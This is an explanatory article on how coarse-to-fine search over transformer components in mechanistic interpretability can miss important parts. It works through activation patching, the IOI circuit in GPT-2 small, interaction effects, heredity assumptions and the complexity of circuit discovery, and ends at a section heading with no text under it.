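# What coarse-to-fine search over model components misses

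## What is coarse-to-fine search over a model's components?

Coarse-to-fine search is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher first tests large groups of parts, such as whole layers, keeps the groups that have a large effect on the behaviour, and then tests only the smaller parts inside those groups. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the insides of trained networks to work out which algorithms they carry out. A large language model has too many parts to test each one in every place where it acts, and narrowing the search step by step removes most of the tests. But the researcher never tests the parts inside a discarded group individually.

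### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means the model assigns the token a higher probability. For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small conventional network of neurons). Every head and MLP takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits.

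Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a vector from each, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight there. The learned query and key matrices set the weights, and the learned value and output matrices set what the head copies. An MLP works on each position separately.

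A component here is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a layer, a head, an MLP block or a neuron. These interventions are easy because components add their outputs to the residual stream. An attention layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can replace one head's output with another vector without changing the others. However, the effect of changing several components on the final answer may not equal the sum of their separate effects, because later components respond to the changed stream.

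Much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. Zero is the obvious replacement, but it is somewhat arbitrary because later components may rely on the average output as if it were a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeros and used averages over a set of reference sentences instead. The replacement can also come from running the model on a different input.

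Activation patching builds on that last option. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher would:

1. choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in";
2. run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, meaning the values that its components compute on the way to the answer;
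3. run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved one;
4. see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
5. repeat for every component of interest.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both sentences are in English and concern a location, so a component that tracks only those facts has a similar activation in both runs, and patching it changes little. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would identify the components that track the language.

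Researchers usually call the prompt that elicits the behaviour the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising whether it is sufficient, and the two can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination. Noising either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already reflects what the head supplied. Restoring the head's output alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, so the neuron doesn't fire.

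Both kinds of test need a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For denoising it is common to rescale it:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full. For noising, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the size of the average change in the metric, over many prompt pairs, when the corrupted value replaces the clean one. They extend the definition to a set of components, all replaced in the same run. A coarse test relies on this extension. A layer is a set of heads acting at a set of positions, and one patched run gives a single number for the whole set.

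### A running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

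A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this rule. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one place to the right |
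| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | attend to the token after the first "John" and signal the repeat by that route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | carry the signal to the end and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
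| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. The position matters more. When Wang and colleagues patched in a reversed position signal, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When they reversed the name signal alone, it fell only to 1.77.

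They found these heads by working backwards from the logits, not by coarse-to-fine search. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components. They found the backup heads only after ablating all the name movers at once. IOI is therefore a useful test case, because what a layer-first search would find can be compared with a fairly detailed account of the circuit produced by another method.

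### Circuit, faithfulness and completeness

The 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, a set of components said to carry out a behaviour. Convention partly determines how much of the behaviour a circuit must account for. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call any sparse set of components and connections a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they accept that the result then depends on the discovery method.

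Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside it. It compares the full model's average logit difference, F(M), with that of the circuit alone, F(C). For IOI, F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. In the example, removing the included sub-circuit from both leaves nothing in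 the circuit, while the model still works, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it, even though removing whole classes of heads showed that it was clearly less complete.

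### How the search proceeds, and what it saves

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and then refining. Nanda briefly describes the full version in *Attribution Patching*. You patch whole layers and split only the important ones into heads. Then you patch those heads across all positions and split only the important ones by position. Here is how it would go on a 15-token IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, with noising.

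First, for each of the 12 layers, we replace the output of all its heads at all positions with the corrupted values and record how far the logit difference falls. We keep the layers where the fall exceeds some threshold. If 3 layers remain, we patch each layer's 12 heads one at a time, still at all positions together, which takes 36 tests. If 6 heads pass, we patch each of them at each of the 15 positions, which takes another 90 tests. The output is a short list of heads and the positions where they matter, such as "head 9.9 at the last token".

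The total is 12 + 36 + 90 = 138 tests. Testing every head at every position would take 12 × 12 × 15 = 2,160, almost sixteen times as many. In general, with L layers of H heads and P positions, a search that keeps k layers and m heads needs L + kH + mP tests instead of L × H × P. The advantage grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. For a model with 80 layers of 64 heads and a 1,000-token prompt, a search that keeps 3 layers and 6 heads takes 6,272 tests instead of 5.12 million. Each test needs a separate run of the model for every prompt pair, so averaging over 30 pairs multiplies both figures by 30. Testing every neuron at every position would take even more tests. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

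This is a greedy search. It keeps or discards each unit based on that unit's measured effect alone, and never revisits the choice. Whether it finds everything that matters depends chiefly on two assumptions, that effects add up and that the computation is concentrated in a few places. The IOI circuit fits the second assumption poorly, because its 26 heads occupy eleven of the twelve layers and no three layers contain more than 13 of them. A looser threshold that kept all eleven layers, and then all 26 heads, would need 12 + 132 + 390 = 534 tests. That is a quarter of the number an exhaustive search needs, but the researcher would have to be willing to keep almost every layer at the first step.

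### How practice varies

Few published studies follow the three steps in exactly this order. The most common departure is to sweep layer and position together by patching the residual stream. This is done one position at a time, because replacing the entire residual stream at some layer would make the rest of the run identical to the run on the other prompt. The test would then be trivial. In Nanda's sweep on IOI, the information that separates the two prompts is at the second subject name in the early layers, moves during layers 7 and 8 (where the S-inhibition heads are), and is at the last token from then on.

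Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did the same over 12 layers and 15 positions, or 180 cells, and then patched each head at the last position only. Patching head 9.9 alone gave a recovery of 1.02, and the other name movers and the negative head 10.7 also stood out. Munigety describes this as recovering the canonical IOI circuit. That seems to overstate the head-level result, because patching heads only at the last token cannot reveal what the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads do at earlier tokens.

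Other studies use the layer step as a guide but don't exclude any components based on it. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines cases where the labels in a prompt's worked examples override the meaning of the item to be classified. In Pythia-1B, a small open model with 16 layers of 8 heads, patching single attention layers gave recoveries of 47.8%, 42.4% and 25.9% for layers 7, 11 and 10, and less than 11% for each of the other thirteen. A strict search would then have tested only the 24 heads in those three layers. The study tested all 128 and found that a group of four carried most of the signal.

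With enough computing power, researchers can skip the layer step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, patches all 1,152 heads one at a time. It then patches the strongest ones together on a separate set of prompts, in groups that double in size from 1 to 128 or more. Patching positions separately or together can also change the result. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patches at single combinations of layer and position, as well as patches at all 34 positions at once. The attention in layer 18 stood out only when all positions were patched at once.

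### Automated relatives

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned the patching work into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC tests edges, the connections through which one component's output feeds another, and has no layer step. It starts with the whole network and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces each edge's activation with its corrupted value, and measures how much further this moves the output distribution from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

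ACDC is greedy in the same sense as the layer-first search, and some of the consequences appear in the original paper. In one case, the order in which ACDC visited edges affected the result. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC failed to recover the negative heads of the IOI circuit.

It is also slow, since every edge needs a forward pass. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It multiplies the difference between each activation's clean and corrupted values by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as that activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for every component at every position. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for all heads at all positions in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. This is a different way to narrow the search, because the first pass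 covers the finest level from the start but is less accurate.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and found only a weak match with true patching effects on one task (an R² of 0.27). Even so, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Kramár and colleagues were more worried about false negatives, which are important components with estimates near zero. These can occur when an attention weight is so close to its limit that the gradient vanishes. More recently, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the table above, ranks 7th on IOI by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Both Nanda and Kramár's team recommend using the estimate to list candidates and then measuring the true patching effects of the top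 ones.

Later variants average the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a gradient at a single point underestimates an edge's effect wherever the metric is flat. One such variant, EAP-IG, is the recommended default in the software library released with *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). The library has thirteen discovery algorithms, including ACDC.

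Researchers still use greedy search by direct intervention. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to pick out a digit of a number in a given base, so that 255 in base 16 at position 0 gives 15. They looked for the attention routes that the answer depends on. Starting from the output positions, they took each earlier token that could feed them and blocked attention to it in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a route if the first drop in accuracy exceeded 0.02, and extended it as long as blocking each further layer lowered accuracy by more than 20% of that first drop. They stopped the scan after two extensions in a row failed this test. They then treated each token they had kept as a new destination and searched back from it.

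The surviving routes made up about 28% of the candidates and gave 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the full models. Of the 18 routes found across the three models, 17 appeared in all three. When Darade and Thorat varied the two thresholds, 21 of 27 repeat searches still found all 17. They claim only that the circuit is sufficient for most of the performance, not that it is minimal or unique. The stopping rule is one reason for that caution, since after two unproductive extensions the search tests no further layers on that route, however much they contribute.

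## What must be true for the narrowing to find everything that matters?

Every decision in a coarse-to-fine search depends on the loss from ablating a single group while the rest of the model stays intact. Whether these losses are enough to find everything that matters depends on how the losses of different components combine. A little notation makes the conditions exact and shows that some failures are much easier to notice than others.

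### Splitting a joint loss into parts

Let S be any set of components, and let loss(S) be the drop in the average logit difference when a researcher ablates all of S in the same run:

loss(S) = F(M) − F(M without S)

A positive loss means that the components in S help with the task. A negative loss means that the model does better without them. For two components a and b, the interaction effect is what remains of the joint loss after subtracting the separate losses:

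I(a, b) = loss(a, b) − loss(a) − loss(b)

For a larger set T, I(T) is what remains of loss(T) after subtracting the separate losses of its members and the interactions of all smaller sets inside it. In general:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × loss(A), summed over all subsets A of T

For a single component, I is simply its own loss. Adding the pieces back up gives the joint loss exactly:

loss(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

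Mathematicians call this the Möbius decomposition. It is an identity, so it holds for every network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the change in a model's logits under ablation, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for activation patching by noising. But the sum has too many terms to compute in full. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it includes 144 separate losses and 10,296 pairwise interactions, and has about 2 × 10^43 terms in total.

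An interaction is positive when ablating both components does more harm than the sum of their separate losses. This happens, for example, when two heads can each do the same job, so ablating one leaves the other in place. Negative interactions often come from chains. In the "Nobel Peace" example, a neuron depends on an earlier head's output, so noising either one breaks the behaviour and noising both does no further harm. If breaking the behaviour causes a loss of 3, each separate loss is 3 and the joint loss is also 3, so the interaction is 3 − (3 + 3) = −3.

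The effect of ablating a whole layer is the sum of the losses from ablating each of its heads alone, plus every interaction among those heads. It does not include interactions between heads in different layers.

### The conditions

Suppose the search discards every group whose loss is smaller in absolute value than some threshold. A unit matters here if its own loss, or an interaction it takes part in, is at least as large as the threshold. Two conditions are then enough for the search to reach every unit that matters.

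The narrowing relies on two assumptions. The first is that effects do not cancel within a group, so if a unit's own loss passes the threshold, the loss of any group containing it does too. The second is heredity, which means that a unit with no effect alone takes part in no important interaction. Under heredity, every unit that matters has a sizeable loss of its own. If effects also do not cancel, that loss still shows at every coarser level, so no step discards a group containing the unit.

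JMP's *Effect Heredity* (2021), a documentation page for a statistics program, defines two strengths of heredity. Strong heredity allows an interaction only if all of its lower-order parts are present, so an interaction between a and b requires both to have effects of their own. Weak heredity requires only a sequence of lower-order parts, so for a pair, one of the two is enough. The search needs strong heredity, because if only a has an effect of its own, the search keeps a and discards b, however large their interaction is.

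Additivity is a stronger assumption because it sets every interaction to zero, and heredity then holds trivially. But additivity doesn't prevent cancellation, since +2 and −2 still add up to 0. Researchers mainly need additivity to sum the separate losses of the heads they have found and call the result the share of the behaviour explained.

Locality, the assumption that the computation sits in a few units at every level, has more to do with the threshold. If 12 layers each contribute 0.25 to a total effect of 3, the effects are additive and all have the same sign, but a threshold of 0.3 discards every layer. No single layer matters by the definition above, so the two conditions hold and the search still finds nothing. A threshold of 0.2 keeps all 12 layers, so the layer step saves no computation.

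### A five-layer example

Consider a model with seven heads in five layers. Layer A has one head worth +2 and one worth −2. Layer B has two heads that replace each other and are jointly worth 3. Layers C and D have one head each, and these two also replace each other and are jointly worth 3. Layer E has a single head worth 1. There are no other interactions. With a threshold of 0.5, a layer-first search gives the following:

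| Layer | Separate losses of its heads | Interactions | Loss from ablating the layer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 and −2 | none | 0 | discarded |
| B | 0 and 0 | +3 between its two heads | 3 | kept, but neither head passes |
| C | 0 | +3 with the head in D | 0 | discarded |
| D | 0 | +3 with the head in C | 0 | discarded |
| E | 1 | none | 1 | kept, and its head passes |

Ablating everything reduces performance by 2 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The search ends with one head, which accounts for 1 of that 7. Layer A violates the no-cancellation condition, and layers B, C and D violate heredity.

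Some of these failures leave evidence. Layer B has a loss of 3, but testing its heads one at a time gives 0 and 0. The researcher can infer from this mismatch that something in the layer interacts, and can confirm it by ablating the two heads together. The evidence for C and D is weaker. The five layer losses add up to 4, while ablating all the layers together gives a loss of 7, so an interaction worth 3 must span at least two layers, but the mismatch doesn't show which ones. There are ten pairs of layers to try, or three if the researcher looks only at pairs of discarded layers, and the interaction could also involve more than two.

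Layer A contributes 0 to both the sum of the layer losses and the total. Only testing its heads individually would reveal the +2 and the −2, and the search never runs those tests because the layer failed its test.

The model performs equally well without layer A, so a small circuit meant only to reproduce the behaviour can leave it out. But layer A must be included when the aim is to list the components that contribute, or to predict what happens when something changes only one of the two heads. The two heads might also balance only on average over the prompts tested.

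Even the comparison with the total can mislead, because interactions of opposite sign offset each other. If we add two more layers that form a chain, with a loss of 3 each and a joint loss of 3, the total rises to 10 and the sum of the layer losses rises from 4 to 10. The two figures now match, but the search still misses C and D. So layers can interact even when the total equals the sum, though a gap between the two does prove that they interact.

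### How statisticians met the same problem

*Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* (Draguljić, Dean and colleagues) traces group testing to Dorfman, who introduced it in 1943 for blood samples, and to Watson, who extended it in 1961 to the factors of an experiment. Blood suits the method because a clean sample doesn't cancel an infected one in the same pool, and two clean samples don't produce a positive pool.

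Sequential bifurcation is a version of coarse-to-fine search for computer simulations with many inputs. *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2012) mentions an ecological model with 281 inputs. The analyst picks a low and a high setting for each input, then switches all the inputs from low to high together to see whether the group has an effect. If it does, the analyst splits the group in two and tests each half, discards any half without a significant effect, and keeps splitting the others until only individual inputs remain.

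Shi and colleagues consider sequential bifurcation the most efficient and effective screening method, provided that three assumptions hold. The output must be close to a second-order polynomial, which has main effects, squared terms and pairwise interactions but no higher-order terms. The analyst must know the sign of every main effect in advance. Finally, two inputs without important main effects must not have an important interaction with each other, an assumption called heredity. *Testing the Assumptions of Sequential Bifurcation for Factor Screening* (2017) states heredity more strictly: an input without an important main effect has no important second-order effects at all. A search over model components needs this stricter version.

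Knowing the sign of each main effect solves the problem of layer A. The analyst can then define "high" as whichever setting raises the output, so no two main effects in a group can cancel. The signs are easy to know in Shi and colleagues' case study of a Chinese supply chain for car parts, because more trucks and more receiving doors obviously shorten the delivery cycle.

Interactions can spoil the results even when every sign is known. In *Controlled Sequential Factorial Design for Simulation Factor Screening*, Shen and Wan (2005) created an artificial system with ten factors and three pairwise interactions, and applied each screening method to it 1,000 times. They counted a main effect of 2 or less as unimportant. With little noise, a form of sequential bifurcation that assumes only main effects labelled one unimportant factor important in all 1,000 runs, and in every run it missed another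 factor whose main effect was above 3. Each of these two factors took part in one interaction, and the wrongly accepted factor's interaction was too small to count as important.

A second form of the method never accepted the unimportant factor and found the other one 87% of the time. For every run in which some inputs are high and the rest are low, the analyst adds a mirror run with all the settings reversed. This doubles the number of runs, but combining each pair removes the influence of pairwise interactions on the estimated main effects.

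Applying mirror runs to the five-layer example gives an instructive result. Let "high" mean ablated. To estimate the effect of layer C, we need four runs:

- ablating A, B and C costs 3, and the mirror run, which ablates D and E, costs 1;
- ablating A and B costs 3, and the mirror run, which ablates C, D and E, costs 4.

Shi and colleagues' formula subtracts each mirror run from its partner, takes the difference between the two results and divides by 4. This gives [(3 − 1) − (3 − 4)] / 4 = 0.75. Doubling the estimate puts it on the same scale as the losses above. C and D are now visible, with the five layers scoring 0, 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, for a total of 7.

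This is because the mirror runs measure C partly with D already ablated, so the estimate averages the loss from ablating C when D is intact, which is 0, with the loss when D is gone, which is 3. A redundant pair therefore satisfies heredity when an analyst averages over the settings of the other inputs, but violates it when every test starts from the intact model. The usual layer-first search always starts from the intact model, so it needs a stricter form of heredity than sequential bifurcation with mirror runs does. But mirror runs still miss layer A, whose estimate remains 0. They also ablate large parts of the model at once, which may push a real network far from the conditions in which it normally works.

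Heredity is a generalisation from experience. JMP's documentation justifies it by observing that factors with small main effects tend not to have significant interactions. Draguljić and colleagues write that strong heredity "fails to hold quite frequently" in applications. They cite three published cases, including a cold-start experiment at Jaguar Cars and a study of friction in motor oil at the Lubrizol Corporation. This is evidence that violations are common enough to plan for, though they don't estimate a failure rate.

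Their preferred strategy is to test interactions from the first stage. If two groups interact, the experimenter then tests pairs of individual factors, one from each group. In the five-layer example, that means ablating all ten pairs of layers, and C and D would stand out with a loss of 3. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs to ablate.

### Does a transformer meet these conditions?

Simulation analysts often have good reasons for their assumptions. Researchers who study transformers mostly don't.

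The assumption that components interact only in pairs can fail. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, ablating one or two of them causes no loss, but ablating all three removes the ability entirely. Every pairwise interaction is then zero, and the three-way term accounts for the entire loss. The IOI circuit has three name movers and eight backups, which makes such higher-order terms quite plausible. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the range between the clean and corrupted activations. A near-linear response is more likely when the two prompts are almost the same.

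Knowing the signs in advance is even less realistic. Researchers have no general rule for predicting whether an unexamined head raises or lowers the right answer's logit, and heads of both kinds can share a layer. In the IOI circuit, layer 10 contains a name mover, a negative name mover and four backups. A head's sign may not even be fixed, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues find heads whose effect changes sign once other heads are removed.

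Heredity fails wherever a model has dormant backups. For IOI, Gong and colleagues report that ablating the name movers together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating them separately. They also prove that a model can contain a backup and an irrelevant component with identical activations, gradients and individual ablation effects, even though only the backup matters once the primary heads are gone. Any per-component score computed from the intact model must then rank the two equally. In the five-layer example, a researcher could not distinguish layer C from a layer that does nothing by refining the single-layer tests, and would have to ablate something else first.

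Locality varies by behaviour, and the spread of the IOI heads over almost every layer already strains it.

However, some evidence suggests that ignoring interactions works well enough for certain purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the attention heads on which a particular skill depends by fitting a purely additive model to measurements on sampled sets of heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 1,024 heads, 300 evaluations were enough to pick out five heads for solving mathematical word problems. Ablating them did about as much damage as ablating five heads chosen by a method that models interactions, which used 500 evaluations to search only 96 heads. The paper concludes that modelling interactions is unnecessary for its use case.

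*ProxySPEX* (2025), the source of that rival method, applied it to a different task, removing many heads from a model in the same family while keeping its accuracy on history questions. Choosing heads by taking their interactions into account gave consistently better accuracy than choosing them with an additive fit. Interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the model's response in the deeper layers.

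These results are compatible. An additive search can find a few heads whose removal does a lot of damage, because each has a large effect on its own. The comparison on word problems doesn't show that the search would also find heads that matter only in combination, so it seems to be weak evidence that a coarse-to-fine search misses little.

### Why splitting is fast, and what the speed depends on

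Repeated splitting can take far fewer tests than ablating each head separately. Suppose that k of n heads are necessary for a behaviour and the rest are irrelevant. A researcher ablates a group of heads and discards the whole group if the behaviour persists. If the behaviour breaks, the researcher halves the group and tests both halves. Each necessary head belongs to only one group at each level of halving, so at most k groups per level are split, and each split adds two tests. With about log₂ n levels, the search takes at most roughly 2k log₂ n tests. For 3 necessary heads among 1,024, that is about 60 tests instead of 1,024. Kramár and colleagues included a hierarchical search among the baselines they ran on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

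The bound has two requirements. First, removal must be monotone, meaning that ablating more components never repairs a behaviour that ablating fewer has broken. Second, any group whose ablation breaks the behaviour must contain a component that is necessary by itself. A redundant pair of heads, like the one in layer B, meets the first requirement but not the second. Ablating a group that contains both heads breaks the behaviour, but once the group is split between them, ablating either half does not, so the search finds no necessary head to explain the failure.

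Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) faced these limits outside language models in *ApproxBrain*, where they search for the neurons that a simulated fly nervous system needs for a task. Their splitting method would need on the order of k log n tests if both requirements held, but they state that their problem doesn't satisfy them, so the method has no worst-case guarantee. As a safeguard, they ablate the parts that passed separately all together. If the combination fails, they remove the parts one at a time instead.

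How often they need the fallback depends on the structure of the system. On artificial systems of 12 units, they never needed it when the effects were additive or when two units were both indispensable. They needed it in 73% of the checks on systems with a redundant pair, and in 75% on systems whose function depends on a threshold number of units.

Mahdavi and colleagues' main test used a published simulator of fly walking with 4,604 neurons. The search always keeps the 145 neurons that carry input or output, and earlier work had found that adding three interneurons to these is enough to produce a walking rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues ran their splitting search from seven random starting points, with a limit of 400 evaluations each. Five runs ended with 148 neurons after 66 to 97 evaluations, and three of those five recovered exactly the published set. The other two stopped at 319 and 4,046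 neurons with most of their evaluations unused. The method may therefore still work well most of the time when its guarantee fails, but a single run gives little indication of whether it has worked. Mahdavi and colleagues also warn that coarse screening can permanently exclude a distributed circuit, because their search keeps a neuron only if it has kept every larger group that contains it.

Removing components one at a time, without putting any back, gets around part of the problem. In the five-layer example, suppose we remove a head whenever the remaining model performs within 0.5 of the full model. We keep both heads in layer A, because removing either one changes the result by 2. We remove one head in layer B, which makes the other indispensable. Likewise, we remove C's head and keep D's. We also keep the head in E. After seven tests, we have a circuit of five heads that reproduces the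 full performance of 7, whereas the layer-first search ended with one head worth 1. Mahdavi and colleagues found something similar on artificial systems of 10 units, where one-at-a-time removal found the smallest sufficient set in all 21 cases and their more elaborate hierarchical search missed it in 11.

But this circuit, though faithful, is incomplete. It leaves out one member of each redundant pair, and the order of removal determines which one. It also includes both heads of layer A, although removing them together would change nothing.

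Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse this kind of result with a toy circuit of six parts, whose outputs combine through exclusive-or (a logical operation in which two equal signals cancel). One part carries the right answer, and two others carry identical signals that cancel. Together these three parts give the right answer, but removing any one of them breaks the circuit. The two cancelling parts therefore look indispensable when tested one at a time but irrelevant when tested as a pair, because removing both leaves the answer correct.

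Hadad and colleagues call a criterion of faithfulness monotone if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They show that under a monotone criterion, removing components one at a time in a single pass always ends with a circuit from which no component or combination of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. The criterion in the five-layer example isn't monotone. The three heads from layers B, D and E alone reproduce the model's performance of 7, but adding only the +2 head from layer A raises it to 9, so the circuit no longer matches the model.

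Real models can violate monotonicity too. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads harms performance on the IOI task less than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues construct monotone criteria by requiring a circuit to stay faithful over whole ranges of inputs and replacement values. Checking such a criterion takes formal verification, which they carried out only on small image classifiers.

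### How hard it is to find a circuit in general

Even a better algorithm is unlikely to find the right circuit in every network without any of these assumptions, as the results in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) suggest. They study how the difficulty of various searches grows with network size in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units.

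One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one particular input. They prove that this is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding them has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set to patch.

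Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for a sufficient circuit remains intractable even when the network's depth and several other features are small (in technical terms, it is W[1]-hard). They also rule out efficient algorithms for approximating the smallest sufficient circuit that come within a fixed distance of the optimum or arbitrarily close to it in proportion, as well as three kinds of probabilistic approximation.

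They also consider redundancy directly, asking whether the output is preserved no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a given set. This problem is coNP-complete, which roughly means that a counterexample is easy to check but a guarantee that none exists is hard to obtain. It becomes manageable when the set is small, however large the network is. A researcher who already suspects that a few heads compensate for one another can therefore test all their combinations, but it is hard to know which heads to suspect.

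A fast search can always find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it. To find one, a researcher can line up all the components and remove them cumulatively from one end. The behaviour works with everything present and fails with everything gone, so it must switch from working to broken somewhere along the line. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping a half that must contain a switch finds one in about log₂ n tests, which is 10 for 1,024 components. This search doesn't assume monotonicity, but the circuit it finds may contain any number of superfluous components.

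Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, which removes one connection at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can share many of the useful properties of minimal ones.

These worst-case results show that any efficient method fails on some networks, but not that GPT-2 small is one of them. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results bear on searches for neurons in transformers, since transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, but the proofs don't directly cover a search over a few hundred attention heads. Training might also produce networks whose structure lets simple searches succeed. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

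## Why does one component's measured importance depend on the others?

So far, every loss has come from noising, which means ablating part of an otherwise intact model. A researcher can also use denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores one component at a time. The same component may then get a very different score, because its effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing during the test, and in denoising the rest is corrupted rather than clean.

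### AND, OR and ADDER gates

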